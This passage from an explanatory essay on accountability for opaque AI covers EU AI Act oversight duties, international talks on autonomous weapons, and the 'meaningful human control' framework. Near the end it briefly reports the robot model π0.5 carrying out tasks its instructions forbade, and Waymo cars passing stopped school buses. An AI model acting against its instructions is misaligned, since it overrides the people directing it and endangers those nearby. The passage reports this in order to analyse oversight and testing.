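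If the robot in Porter's care home counts as high-risk, the Act requires the home to train someone to supervise it. The manufacturer must state in the instructions how accurate the robot is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. The carer needs to know what the robot does badly and how to stop it, but the Act does not require her to know why the network produced a particular movement.

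A person appointed to oversee a robot still has limited reflexes and attention. If the robot wrenches a resident's shoulders within half a second, a carer with a stop button may be too late, and the home could still blame her as the person in charge. She would then be close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The duty to train her and give her real authority offers some protection, because an employer who neglected it would struggle to put all the blame on her.

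These duties do not apply to people who use AI for private purposes, so a father at home has no duty under the Act to study his robot's limitations. They are not yet in force for anyone else. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for certain uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The delay also affects compensation, because breach of a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that a product is defective, and a victim cannot use that presumption for a requirement that did not yet apply.

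### Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate

In war, an operator's instruction can itself be unlawful. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed an explicit ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

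A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The text would prohibit using such a system if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". Those responsible for the system would have to restrict the types of targets, area, duration and number of attacks. The system should also not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by learning during use.

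Even with such limits, a commander cannot predict each attack. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in one attack out of fifty. The chance of at least one mistake is 18% over ten attacks and 87% over a hundred. If the weapon is limited to ten attacks in a defined area, the commander also knows that it can cause at most ten explosions, all inside that area. That may be all she needs to foresee in an empty desert, but beside a village, an 18% risk of hitting the wrong target could make the order unlawful.

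In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep this prohibition, along with draft requirements that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but be protected again by the time the weapon strikes.

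The British organisation Article 36 places more weight on explanation. It argues that opacity makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do and to hold someone accountable for it. A legal requirement of "explicability" would prohibit some ways of building weapons, give officials a basis for examining new ones and help courts judge how people had used the weapons it allowed. But a weapon can be opaque and still reliable, as the tomato sorter is. If thorough testing allows a commander to anticipate and limit such a weapon's effects, it could pass a test of effects and still fail a strict requirement of explicability.

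A good record in tests is less reassuring for such a weapon than for a medicine, because an enemy has every reason to create conditions that no tester thought of. This weakens any argument for the weapon that relies on its test record alone, as London's argument for aspirin does. Explanations also matter because the relatives of a person killed by mistake may want to know why it happened, even if such mistakes are rare.

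The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require someone to approve each attack. The weapons must pass realistic tests, work as expected against an enemy that adapts, and stay within the time and area the commander intended. Operators must be able to understand the controls, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban unpredictable weapons outright, and a network that nobody can explain could meet its conditions if it performed well enough.

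The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

The same Xinhua article summarises a Washington Post investigation into the last day of the expert group's talks in September. According to the investigation, American and Russian diplomats had the text stripped of requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and of a provision for people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The group's chair told a United Nations committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

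In November the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and early on 21 November the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. A reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed overnight. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome.

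Existing law still governs these weapons, but it may not make the commander in Sparrow's example criminally liable when her aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers against her wishes. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. It also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but a machine cannot commit a crime in the legal sense. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to send the aircraft was criminal. Her state could owe reparations even if no one were convicted.

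The expert group's December 2025 draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". But it held people accountable for "their decisions" about the weapons, so it also did not specify how much of the machine's behaviour counts as the commander's decision.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate in 2013, and campaigners and diplomats have since disagreed about what it requires. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' working knowledge of a system as a key part of meaningful human control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

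The most detailed philosophical account comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, apply it to cars. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons, intentions and goals of the relevant people, and changes when these change.
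- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and also understands that others may hold her morally responsible for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer. The relevant people can include engineers, legislators and other road users, so a car can be under meaningful human control while its passenger sleeps. A car can also lack such control while someone is driving it. If a driver floors the accelerator and speeds down a residential street, the car follows his command but doesn't respond to the reasons for the speed limit.

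A driverless car that comes up behind a school bus has a reason to stop if children are getting off, but it may pass if the bus is parked and empty. The car meets the tracking condition here if it behaves differently in the two cases. Testers can check this even if the car's network is a black box, by staging both situations and watching what it does. Waymo's cars failed such a test on real roads when they drove past stopped buses, and π0.5 failed one in the laboratory when it carried out tasks that its instructions forbade.

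Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. A network might stop for a school bus's flashing red lights without detecting the children, and so drive past a bus whose lights are broken. Testers would discover this only if they thought to turn the lights off. Interpretability methods might reveal it sooner, if they work on that network.

Whether a person meets the tracing condition depends on how much understanding it requires. Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree, combining practical skill with knowledge of how the system functions. If the condition required an explanation of every movement, no one could meet it for a black box. An engineer who tests the car may meet it if she only has to know what the car can do, where it fails and how often, although she knows only the kinds of failure she has seen. McGee met the condition only in part, because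 he knew that watching the road was his job but wrongly believed that the car would brake for a parked vehicle.

The passenger in a driverless taxi usually does not meet the tracing condition, so the responsible person has to be someone at the company. The UK will publish a register of the companies that answer for approved cars, so victims will know where to send a claim. But a company can be on the register without employing anyone who understands the car well enough to meet the condition.
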